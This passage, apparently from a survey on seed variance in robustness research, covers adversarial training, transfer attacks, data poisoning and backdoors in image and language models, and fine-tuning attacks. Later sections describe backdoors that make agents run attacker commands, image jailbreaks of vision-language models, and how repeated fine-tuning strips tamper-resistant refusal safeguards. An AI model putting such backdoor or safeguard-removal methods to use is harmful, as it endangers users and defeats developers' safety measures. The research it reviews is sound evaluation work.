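Accuracy varied less than robustness partly because of the stopping rule. Each network stopped training when it first reached 99.4% on the test set, which forced the accuracies to be nearly equal. The rule also let some networks train longer than others, which could explain some of the spread in robustness.

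A missing proof can also mean that the verifier ran out of time. A network whose weights make proofs slow would look less robust than it is. Running PGD on the images without a proof would show how many an attacker can break.

The Mars evidence is weaker. The significant result used the largest of six standard deviations. The other five were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, smaller than five of the 11 published gains, and even these may be due largely to the small test set. If all ten networks were equally robust on average, and chance alone decided which images had proofs, 100 images would give a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Networks tend to agree on which images are difficult, which would lower that figure, so some of the difference between seeds is probably real.

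The same noise lowers the correlation between halves, because 50 images are too few to measure a small difference between networks. A correlation of 0.31 from ten networks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the test was too small to show whether differences between the Mars seeds persisted from one half to the other.

These numbers may not apply to the 11 papers, mainly because Le and Cao trained their networks with nothing in the loss to reward robustness. The perturbations were correspondingly small, at 0.007 for MNIST compared with the 0.3 common in tests of robust networks. The surveyed papers set out to improve certified robustness, so their networks might vary much less.

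### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarially trained networks vary much less. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports a mean robust accuracy of 54.44% for ten large CIFAR-10 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. For smaller networks, the standard deviation is 0.18 points over five runs in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) and 0.28 points over five seeds in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). *RobustBench* found that rerunning AutoAttack on a fixed network changes the score by far less, so most of the variation must come from training.

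Robustness varies less between seeds after adversarial training, probably because this training directly penalises errors on attacked images, so every seed leads to a network with low loss on them. Ordinary training does not control robustness. The tests also differ, since robust accuracy on thousands of images at one moderate perturbation size varies less than a count of proofs on 100 images.

Confirming a small difference between methods still takes several seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.39 points per network, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so a half-point gain from one run of each could easily be luck. The spread can be larger under other threat models. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), where the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount, the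 spread was between 0.2 and 0.7 points over three runs.

Certified robustness can also vary little between seeds. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares training methods for randomised smoothing by the average distance from an image within which the guarantee holds. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of this distance was at most 0.4% of its mean on MNIST and between 0.5% and 4% on CIFAR-10. The roughly equivalent figure for Le and Cao's MNIST networks is the 14% calculated above. Using an average distance also avoids having to choose one perturbation size on a steep curve.

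Other kinds of certified training are less dependable. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network can take when the input changes, and trains the network to give the right answer over the whole range. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019), one of the 11 papers in the survey, reports large differences between initialisations with IBP. With random initial weights, the computed ranges are so wide that they give training little guidance, and some runs never recover. The paper's method starts with tighter bounds and gradually switches to IBP.

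*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) shows how researchers can unintentionally publish results from a favourable seed. The researchers reran IBP with ten seeds, and the results in their main table for two MNIST networks, 74% and 86.8%, were each the best of the ten. They had expected this because they had tuned the training settings on that seed. They judged that the spread did not change their conclusions, but they lacked the resources to repeat the other training methods.

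### When single-step training collapses

A different kind of seed dependence appears when developers try to speed up adversarial training. PGD needs many gradient steps for every batch of training images, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), training with FGSM took less than a third as long as training with PGD. But with single-step training, accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to zero while the network continues to resist the one-step attack used in training. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

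In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the fixed step size. The training attack always changes the image by about the same amount, so the network can learn to answer correctly at that distance but not at smaller ones. After a collapse, one of their networks resisted one-step attacks of size 6/255 but did badly against attacks of 2/255. PGD finds these errors by taking smaller steps.

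Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches to observe catastrophic overfitting. Between two saved copies, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The network lost about 70% of its robustness along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and so provided almost no signal for reversing the collapse.

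The seed matters most when the training settings are close to the point where training fails. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain FGSM training gave a robust accuracy of 74.72% (standard deviation 0.37 points) at a perturbation size of 2/255, and 0.00% for all three seeds at 10/255. Between those sizes, training may fail with some seeds but not others.

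Pan found a large difference between seeds with a new single-step method at 8/255. Two of four seeds produced networks with about 50.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two collapsed to about 7.5%. The mean, 29.1%, is far from the accuracy of any of the four networks. The collapse was less visible under 50-step PGD, a weaker attack, against which the two failed networks still scored about 25%.

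Whether a seed collapses also depends on the training code. When Pan added code to take measurements during training, it disturbed the sequence of random numbers and changed which seeds collapsed. A different version of the training program could also change which ones collapse.

Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods with three seeds each on CIFAR-10. These are five of them, evaluated with AutoAttack:

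| Training method | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 0.08 points |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99% | 0.15 points |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 points |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 5.33 points |
| ELLE (single-step) | 32.46% | 25.27 points |

The ELLE figures are consistent with two networks near 47% and one near 3%, so a single run would usually have made the method look respectable. Plain FGSM has a small standard deviation, but when Pan retrained it under the benchmark's rules, training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds tried. The benchmark averages the weights over time and keeps the version that did best on a validation set, so each failed run still produces a mediocre network. The final scores can therefore vary little even when training fails every time.

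Several changes make collapse less likely. Wong and colleagues started the step from a random point, but Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that this fails at larger perturbation sizes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports occasional collapses even at the recommended settings. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues used random noise up to twice the perturbation limit and did not force the result back within the limit. This prevented collapse in tests where a smaller random start had failed.

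Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. With this remedy, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their robust accuracies were between 50.19% and 50.61%. Pan acknowledges that four successes are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. This bound comes from the same calculation as for failed restarts, $1-0.05^{1/4}$, which applies to any claim that a training method is stable. Ruling out a collapse rate above 10% would take 29 runs without a collapse.

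### The scale of the initial weights

Developers also choose how large the random initial weights are, and this choice can affect robustness. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied it in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items. An attacker can alter the data attached to the nodes, or add and remove links. For changes of size $\epsilon$ to the node data, they proved that the expected worst-case change in the output is at most

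$$\gamma=\epsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right)\sum_u \hat w_u.$$

Here $T$ is the number of layers and $t$ is the number of training epochs. $W_0^{(i)}$ are the initial weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ are the weights that training converges to. The last sum depends only on how the nodes are linked. The bound includes a product over layers because each layer can amplify the change it receives, and larger weights amplify it more.

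The term in brackets bounds the size of the weights after $t$ steps. With a suitably small learning rate, each gradient descent step at most doubles the distance between the weights and $W_*$. That distance starts at no more than $\|W_0\|+\|W_*\|$, so after $t$ steps it is at most $2^t(\|W_0\|+\|W_*\|)$. Adding $\|W_*\|$ to this gives a bound on the size of the weights, and that bound is never more than the term in brackets. Smaller initial weights and fewer epochs therefore give a smaller bound.

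A smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network, though. The bound includes the factor $2^t$, which is about $10^{30}$ after 100 epochs, but if training converges, the distance to $W_*$ shrinks instead of doubling. Ennadir and colleagues point out that a low learning rate allows a much smaller factor, which grows roughly in proportion to $t$. In their experiments, some initialisation methods made networks up to 50% more robust under attack than others did, without reducing performance on unaltered data. Setting all the initial weights near zero is not an option, because the network then learns poorly.

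This result concerns the distribution from which a developer draws the weights, and gives little evidence about the effect of a particular draw. Two seeds with the same distribution give initial weights of almost the same overall size. For 10,000 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the square root of the sum of squares varies by only about 0.7% between seeds. Differences as large as those in MNIST certified robustness therefore need another explanation. The number of epochs is one candidate, because the stopping rule let it vary, but nobody has tested this.

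### Are the same images vulnerable?

Adversarially trained networks mostly have the same vulnerabilities when they are trained from different random weights. Pan took 16 networks that had not collapsed, recorded which of 500 images each one still classified correctly under AutoAttack, and compared every pair of networks with Kendall's tau. This coefficient is 1 when two networks rank the images identically by difficulty and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.82. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual version of tau equals the phi coefficient from the previous section. At a robust accuracy of 50%, 0.82 would then mean that two networks disagree on about 9% of images.

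Those networks came from different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed. Much of the agreement also reflects how difficult the images are in general, since a ranking based on unaltered images gave a coefficient of 0.79. A collapsed network agreed with the others much less, at 0.39. Disagreement on 9% of images is still consistent with the small standard deviations above, because if changes are equally likely in both directions, robust accuracy on 10,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

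Two networks that are vulnerable on the same image may be fooled by different changes to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, trained networks that differed only in their initial weights and had the same accuracy and overall resistance to attack. They attacked the same image on each network and plotted where the adversarial examples lay along two randomly chosen input dimensions. The points were widely scattered, and Wang and colleagues concluded that each network has its own weak spots.

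The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Mądry and colleagues found that attack runs from different starting points end far apart even on a single network, so results from different networks could be scattered even if the networks all had the same weak spots. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out nearly all of the image. A more direct test is to make an adversarial example for one network and try it on another.

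### Attacks transferred from a substitute network

An attacker who can't inspect the victim model may train a substitute, make adversarial examples that fool it, and hope they also fool the victim. Katzir and Elovici tested an attacker who knows everything about the victim except its initial weights. They used one substitute to make 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 MNIST digits, then tried them on 100 networks with the same design and training data. On average, an example fooled 8% of these networks. In a similar test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the figure was 36%.

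Transfer rates varied mostly from image to image. On MNIST, the transfer rates of adversarial examples made from the same image had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 over all examples. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 19 and 45. If one perturbation of an image transferred well, others tended to as well, but few examples on either dataset fooled nearly all the victim models.

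Katzir and Elovici trained two CIFAR-10 substitutes that differed only in their initial weights and ran the attack with identical settings on both. The two substitutes gave the same transfer result in 80% of cases. Excluding the cases that never transferred, they agreed in only 27%. These figures imply that about 73% of all cases never transferred, so the high overall agreement came mainly from shared failures. The 27% is a harsh measure because it leaves out agreement on failures.

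They conclude that nobody can predict whether a particular example will fool a particular unseen network, and that transfer is therefore a minor threat from attackers who can't risk failing. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, may have only one chance. The evidence supports this for an attacker with one image and one attempt. It is less convincing for an attacker who can choose among many images, since the transfer rate depended heavily on the image, and the attacker could estimate it with a set of substitute networks.

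Their attack also made transfer difficult because it produces examples very close to the substitute's decision boundary, where a slight difference in the victim's boundary can make them fail. The type of attack also mattered in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), in which Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tried several attacks on a group of image classifiers. Two of the classifiers had the same design but different initial weights and data order. One-step FGSM examples transferred best, and examples from one of the multi-step attacks transferred worst.

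The total number of adversarial examples that transfer can be similar across seeds even when the specific examples that transfer differ. *TREND* (2020) reports that, for ten CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds, an average of 8,166 adversarial images transferred, with a standard deviation of 104. The average transfer rate from one substitute network may therefore be a good estimate for others of the same design, but it doesn't predict which examples will transfer.

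Networks trained from different seeds share some weaknesses. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) compared two networks with independent initial weights after each training step. The directions in which small input changes did the most harm began to line up within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had improved. This suggests that some shared weaknesses come from the data and appear very early in training. But Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones. Combined with Pan's results, this suggests that adversarially trained networks tend to fail on the same images, but often in response to different changes.

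Starting two models from the same weights does not guarantee that an attack on one will work on the other. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes four models that take both pictures and text, with identical initial weights and overlapping training data. A picture optimised to make one of them comply with harmful requests raised that model's rate of harmful yet helpful responses to about 87.5%, but the rate on the other three rose only from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Pictures optimised against a model after one epoch of training stopped working after a few more epochs, even with the same seed.

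## How reliable is a poisoning attack when the attacker cannot choose the victim's seed?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some training examples, and a developer unknowingly trains a model on them. Some attackers aim to make the trained model misclassify one particular image, called the target. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture or an unusual phrase.

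A poisoner has to finish the attack before the victim model exists, so they can't keep trying until something works, as someone attacking a finished model can. The trained model also depends on the developer's seed, so the same poisoned dataset can compromise the model in one training run and fail in the next. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) uploaded one poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers on customers' data, and trained five models on it. One model gave the target image the attacker's label, while the other four only ranked that label among their top five guesses.

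### Four kinds of repetition

The attack in *Witches' Brew* makes slight changes to about 1% of the training images, whose labels still look correct to a person. It searches for changes that push the network's weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The search and its evaluation involve four kinds of repetition:

| What the researchers repeat | Usual number on CIFAR-10 | Problem it addresses |
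|---|---|---|
| The search for the poison ($R$) | 8 | A search can end at a poor local optimum |
| Models used while crafting ($K$) | 1 | The poison may suit only one set of weights |
| Target cases ($n$) | 10 | Some images are easier to attack than others |
| Victim trainings per case ($m$) | 8 | The victim's seed may be lucky or unlucky |

The first two are part of the attack and can make it stronger, while the last two are part of the measurement. Each case has a randomly chosen target, wrong class and set of images to alter, and the reported success rate is the average over all 80 training runs.

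Restarts help a poisoner less than they help someone attacking a finished image classifier. The poisoner can release only one dataset, and picks the one with the best alignment score on a model of their own. Eight restarts therefore give one chance of success, not eight, and the formula $1-(1-p)^R$ does not apply. Restarts help only to the extent that the score predicts success on networks that haven't been trained yet. Geiping and colleagues plotted success against computing time and found that more restarts helped even with a single crafting model, and that it was worthwhile to increase $R$ along with the number of crafting models, $K$.

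The figures for $K$ come from 100 fixed cases with a tighter limit on pixel changes. Using four ResNet-18 crafting models instead of one raised the success rate from 45% to 55% on ResNet-18 victims and from 36% to 37% on a second design, but lowered it from 8% to 7% on a third, VGG11. Using six models, two of each design, raised success on VGG11 to 35%. With 100 cases, the 10-point gain on ResNet-18 could be chance, but the rise to 35% on VGG11 is too large to be chance. Crafting against several models therefore helped most when the attacker did not know the victim's design.

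In tests by Geiping and colleagues, random crops and flips during the victim's training hindered the attack more than new initial weights did. Without crops and flips, the attack succeeded in all 80 trainings, each from fresh weights. With them, success fell to 32.5%, then rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the poison. Geiping and colleagues present this as a replacement that takes less compute than an ensemble of eight crafting models, which had reached 78.75%.

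### More targets or more retrainings?

Eighty trainings on ten targets provide much less information about the average success rate than 80 trainings on 80 targets. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true success rate between targets, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between trainings on the same target. The standard error of the measured success rate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}.$$

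Retraining more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose the attack succeeds in 90% of trainings for half of all possible targets and in 10% for the other half. The average success rate is 50%, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.09.

| Targets | Trainings per target | Total trainings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 40.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 13.1 points |
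| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.6 points |

With ten targets, running eight times as many trainings lowers the standard error by less than 3 points. The published figures show the same effect. For the 32.5% result, Geiping and colleagues report a standard error of 12.3 points, correctly calculated from the ten per-target averages. Treating the 80 trainings as independent would have given 5.2 points.

Retraining several times on the same target shows whether the attack's success depends on the target or on the seed. A success rate of 50% could mean that the attack always works on half the targets, or that it works half the time on every target. An attacker who cares about one particular image needs to know which is true. One training run per target cannot distinguish these cases. With eight, the difference is clear, because a target with a 50% success rate would give eight identical outcomes less than 1%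 of the time.

The best split for measuring the average depends on what each part costs. If crafting a poison costs $c$ and training a victim costs $t$, the standard result from survey sampling is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c}{t}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example, if crafting a poison and training a victim take equal compute, the formula gives 0.75, so one training per target is best. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an older attack, MetaPoison, took the equivalent of 8,893 epochs (passes through the training data) to craft one poison, while training a victim took 40. With those figures, the formula gives about 11 trainings per target. Their own attack needs only about one epoch of crafting, so if they had only wanted to estimate the average, they would have done better to use more targets and train once for each.

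They tested ImageNet this way, but with only ten targets. They report an 80% success rate, or 8 out of 10, when the attack altered 0.05% of the images. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 44% to 97%.

### Old attacks under a common protocol

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) examined how earlier papers had tested their poisoning attacks. The feature collision paper used 30 trials per experiment and the convex polytope paper used 50, always on the same pretrained models. The hidden-trigger backdoor paper showed ten trials with random class pairs on CIFAR-10. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 trials, 9 with 30 and 7 with 50.

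The first two papers also chose their class pairs. One mostly tried to get a plane classified as a frog, and the other a frog as a ship. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used random pairs instead, feature collision's success rate rose from 80% to 92%, and convex polytope's rose from 83% to 88%, a difference of about one standard error. These changes are smaller than their description of a dramatic change suggests. The original pairs were therefore not unusually easy, and if anything they made feature collision look weaker.

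Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, each with a newly drawn target and set of images to alter. They first recreated each attack's original conditions. Then they added the optimiser, data normalisation and random crops and flips that developers normally use. Finally, they tested the attacks on a common benchmark in which every victim trained from random weights, the attacker could alter 500 images, and no pixel could change by more than 8/255.

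| Attack | Original conditions | Normal training methods | Common benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2.7% |

(The 12% comes from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 19%.)

Small samples explain little of this collapse. All four attacks still worked under their original conditions when the number of trials rose to 100. They failed when the conditions changed. Three of the four had originally attacked pretrained networks that needed only fine-tuning, so training from scratch was a harder test than their designers intended. More trials under the original conditions would have narrowed the error bar around 92% without revealing this weakness.

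Two careful evaluations of the same attack can also give different results on this benchmark. On MobileNetV2, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 25% success rate for the *Witches' Brew* attack, while its inventors measured 36%. Both groups measured 45% and 8% on the other two network architectures. Sampling error alone could produce an 11-point gap, but using the same targets should have made such a gap less likely, so the set-ups may also have differed slightly.

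On a larger image collection, the benchmark uses only 25 trials to save computation. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 44% of the time there and *Witches' Brew* 32%. Each rate has a standard error of more than 9 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the two attacks.

Some backdoors depend on the training seed much more than others. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports success rates for four image backdoors over five training seeds, with 5% of the training data poisoned. For three of them, the rate varied by less than half a percentage point. For the fourth, WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of the five runs produced a noticeably weaker backdoor. The stability of one backdoor is therefore little help in guessing how many seeds another needs.

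### Three seeds for a language model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which anyone can contribute to. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They used eight combinations of model size and amount of clean text, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each of these 24 configurations with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

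With 250 documents, all the models learned the backdoor, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 500 documents, the range from lowest to highest result over the three seeds overlapped for all model sizes throughout training.

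With three successes out of three, the failure rate for any single configuration could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, by the calculation used above for failed restarts. But if the failure rate is the same for all eight combinations of size and data, pooling the 24 models trained with 250 documents lowers the upper bound to 12%. The evidence for the general claim is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 13-billion-parameter model alone, which was trained only three times with 250 documents.

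Results can vary far more for a backdoor that is harder to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and left the later stages clean. The backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's command when a request mentions a certain kind of file path. The table shows the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the command, for each of three seeds. (The paper gives the mean, lowest and highest values, from which the middle one follows.)

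| Parameters | Lowest seed | Middle seed | Highest seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.5% | 8.2% | 30.6% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.4% | 47.8% | 83.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 87.9% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 92.7% |

Each figure for a single seed is based on almost 32,000 responses, so its sampling error is tiny. The uncertainty about a model trained with a new seed comes from having only three seeds, and testing more prompts would not reduce it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0% to 100%.

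Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The averages support this, and all three of the largest models scored higher than any of the medium ones. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 20. That is the strongest evidence that comparing three seeds with three others can give using only the order of the results. With a second kind of trigger, a rare string of characters, the averages also rose with model size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%, but the ranges overlapped.

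### A sharp threshold that came from one seed

Results from a single seed can also mislead about how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. The adapters were meant to detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made them label such prompts as harmless. In a first series with one seed, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25, which looks like a sudden jump.

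Lelle then trained three adapters at every number of examples from 15 to 24. Average success rose gradually from 31% to 94%, with large differences between seeds in the middle of the range. The average was 10 points lower at 22 examples than at 21, but this dip is well within the noise, since the standard deviation at 22 was 22 points.

Lelle attributes the variation to which examples the attacker happened to poison. This is plausible, but the same seed also set the initial weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoned examples from the effects of the other two. The distinction matters because an attacker can choose which examples to poison. In Lelle's scenario the attacker also trains the adapter before publishing it, and so could train several and release the one with the strongest backdoor. The average over seeds would then understate the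 threat.

*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models during fine-tuning, varied the data seed, which determines the poisoned examples the model sees. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, the median standard error over three seeds was 5.1 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single run. A few combinations varied much more, including one with an average of 63.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

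### When retraining costs too much to repeat

Pretraining one of the 4-billion-parameter models took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end processors. Ten more seeds would have taken another 45 days on the same hardware, and models of commercial size require far more computation.

A single run can still show that an attack is possible. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the training text, they could run only one seed. The attack still worked on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger and on none without it. This shows that such a small amount of poison can survive the whole training process, but one seed can't show how often it does.

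Comparisons between single runs are much weaker evidence. With 0.01% of the text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts, less than with a twentieth as much poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from using one seed. The series also starts from a single seed's result. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they used the seed with the highest success rate of their three, 20.0%. The average was 10.5% and the lowest 3.8%, so the series exaggerates how steeply success falls as the poison is reduced.

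When the budget is limited, it makes sense to repeat the experiments whose outcomes are most uncertain. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid service, they ran most experiments on their two smaller datasets twice, and added a third run for the numbers of poisoned examples where results varied most. They ran most experiments on the largest dataset only once because of the cost. For another model, they trained five times at each setting and highlighted the median. A median can hide an unreliable attack, a problem that showing every run avoids. If an attack fails in 30% of trainings, the median of five will still be a success 84% of the time.

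Researchers can also repeat only the stages after pretraining, several times from one pretrained model, to measure how much of the variation arises there. For the 4-billion-parameter model, those stages together used about 6% as much processor time as pretraining. After pretraining alone, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% over the three seeds, but after the next stage it ranged only from 83.8% to 97.7%. A large difference between pretrained models can therefore mostly disappear later, and measuring the backdoor before the later stages would have exaggerated how much the seed matters.

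Retraining also doesn't test whether the poison reaches the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much poison posted in public discussion areas of websites survives web crawling and later filtering. If a filter removes most of an attacker's documents, a success rate measured with all of them in place is too high. Geiping and colleagues tested a version of this by randomly deleting 70% of a victim's training data, poison included, and the attack still worked in three of five runs.

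The average success rate over trainings measures the threat to one model. But poison on a public website can end up in the training data of many developers, or of several versions of one developer's model, and each training gives the attacker another chance.

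## Can repeating a fine-tuning attack overturn a claim of robustness?

Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains them further, which is called fine-tuning, can choose the training seed, whereas a data poisoner has to accept the developer's. They can also repeat the fine-tuning ten times and keep the version they like best. A small amount of fine-tuning removes the refusal training of ordinary open models, and developers can't rely on filters or monitoring because the attacker runs the model on their own computer. Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights that fine-tuning cannot easily undo.

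Averaging over fine-tuning runs understates the risk to a safeguard meant to resist fine-tuning, because an attacker can repeat the attack with different seeds and keep the best result. Suppose a safeguarded model scores 28% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which is close to guessing. A failed attack leaves the score at 28%, while a successful one restores it to 70%.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Average score after the attack | Average number of runs to the first success | Chance of at least one success in 20 runs |
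|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.4% | 100 | 18% |
| 5% | 30.1% | 20 | 64% |
| 20% | 36.4% | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 2 | more than 99.9% |

In the second row, the average score is only 2 points above the safeguarded model's, but an attacker who can run the attack 20 times will probably succeed.

### Five reruns of two published evaluations

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether repetition alone could defeat two published safeguards. The first, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text and then trains the model against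 simulated fine-tuning attacks (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks on the released models with the original code, data and settings. They ran each attack five times with different seeds. Essentially the only change was the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently for each run.

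RepNoise was tested at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of them, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model that scored almost the same as an unprotected model after the same attack.

For TAR, they repeated three attacks on a model with restricted biology knowledge. The model started near 25% on the hazardous-knowledge test, the score expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, compared with about 71% for the original model without TAR. The test has 1,273 questions, so its sampling error of about 1.4 points can't explain a rise from 25% to 60%.

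For both safeguards, the published results lay within the range of the reruns, so the original measurements were plausible single draws. The reruns overturned only the conclusion that the safeguards would hold.

Five runs are enough to refute a claim of this kind but not to measure how often the attack works. If one of five runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.5% to 72%. Five failures would not have confirmed that the safeguard was robust either, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

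### Evaluations without any randomness

The RepNoise code did not shuffle the data and always chose the model's most likely next word, so it contained no randomness. A researcher who reran it to check the result would have got the same number every time, and might have taken that as a sign of reliability.

TAR's code specified shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that a library function could undo it by replacing the random order with a fixed one or overriding the user's seed. A PGD script that resets its seed before each restart has the same problem. An evaluator can detect it by printing the first few training examples of each run and checking whether they differ.

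### Bad luck or a badly tuned attack?

When an attack works with some seeds and fails with others, the evaluator should find out why before doing more runs. Qi and colleagues plotted the training loss for two of the attacks that often failed against TAR. In the first few steps, the gradients were very large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting weight changes were large enough to break the model, and that this is why it did badly on the test.

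This probably also explains why the order of the examples mattered. The first few batches determine the first few updates, and in an unstable phase a small difference in those updates can grow into a large difference in the final model.

Qi and colleagues then modified the attack to keep the early updates small. The loss fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the table above, this corresponds to raising the success rate per run from a middle value to nearly 100%. The earlier failures were therefore mostly due to poor tuning, and the seed determined only which of the poorly tuned runs succeeded.

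Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a related problem while developing TAR. With one version of their training objective, the model made the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the attack. They switched to an objective that kept the loss high throughout the simulated attacks. The loss curves from Qi and colleagues suggest that the released model's robustness still depended on early instability, at least against some attacks.

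Repeating the attack also undermined the claim that RepNoise is robust. Its custom training code calculated the loss on every token, including the filler that pads short examples to a common length. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a widely used training library and calculated the loss only on the answers, it succeeded more often, and the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the attack data, which could have made the attack look more effective than it was. However, the protected model did no better when they used separate data.

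A large spread between seeds is thus a useful warning. It can mean that the attack is close to working reliably, and a few runs spent fixing its training may help more than many repeats. A small spread does not rule out a problem with the attack, because a broken attack can fail with every seed.

### Averages over many attacks

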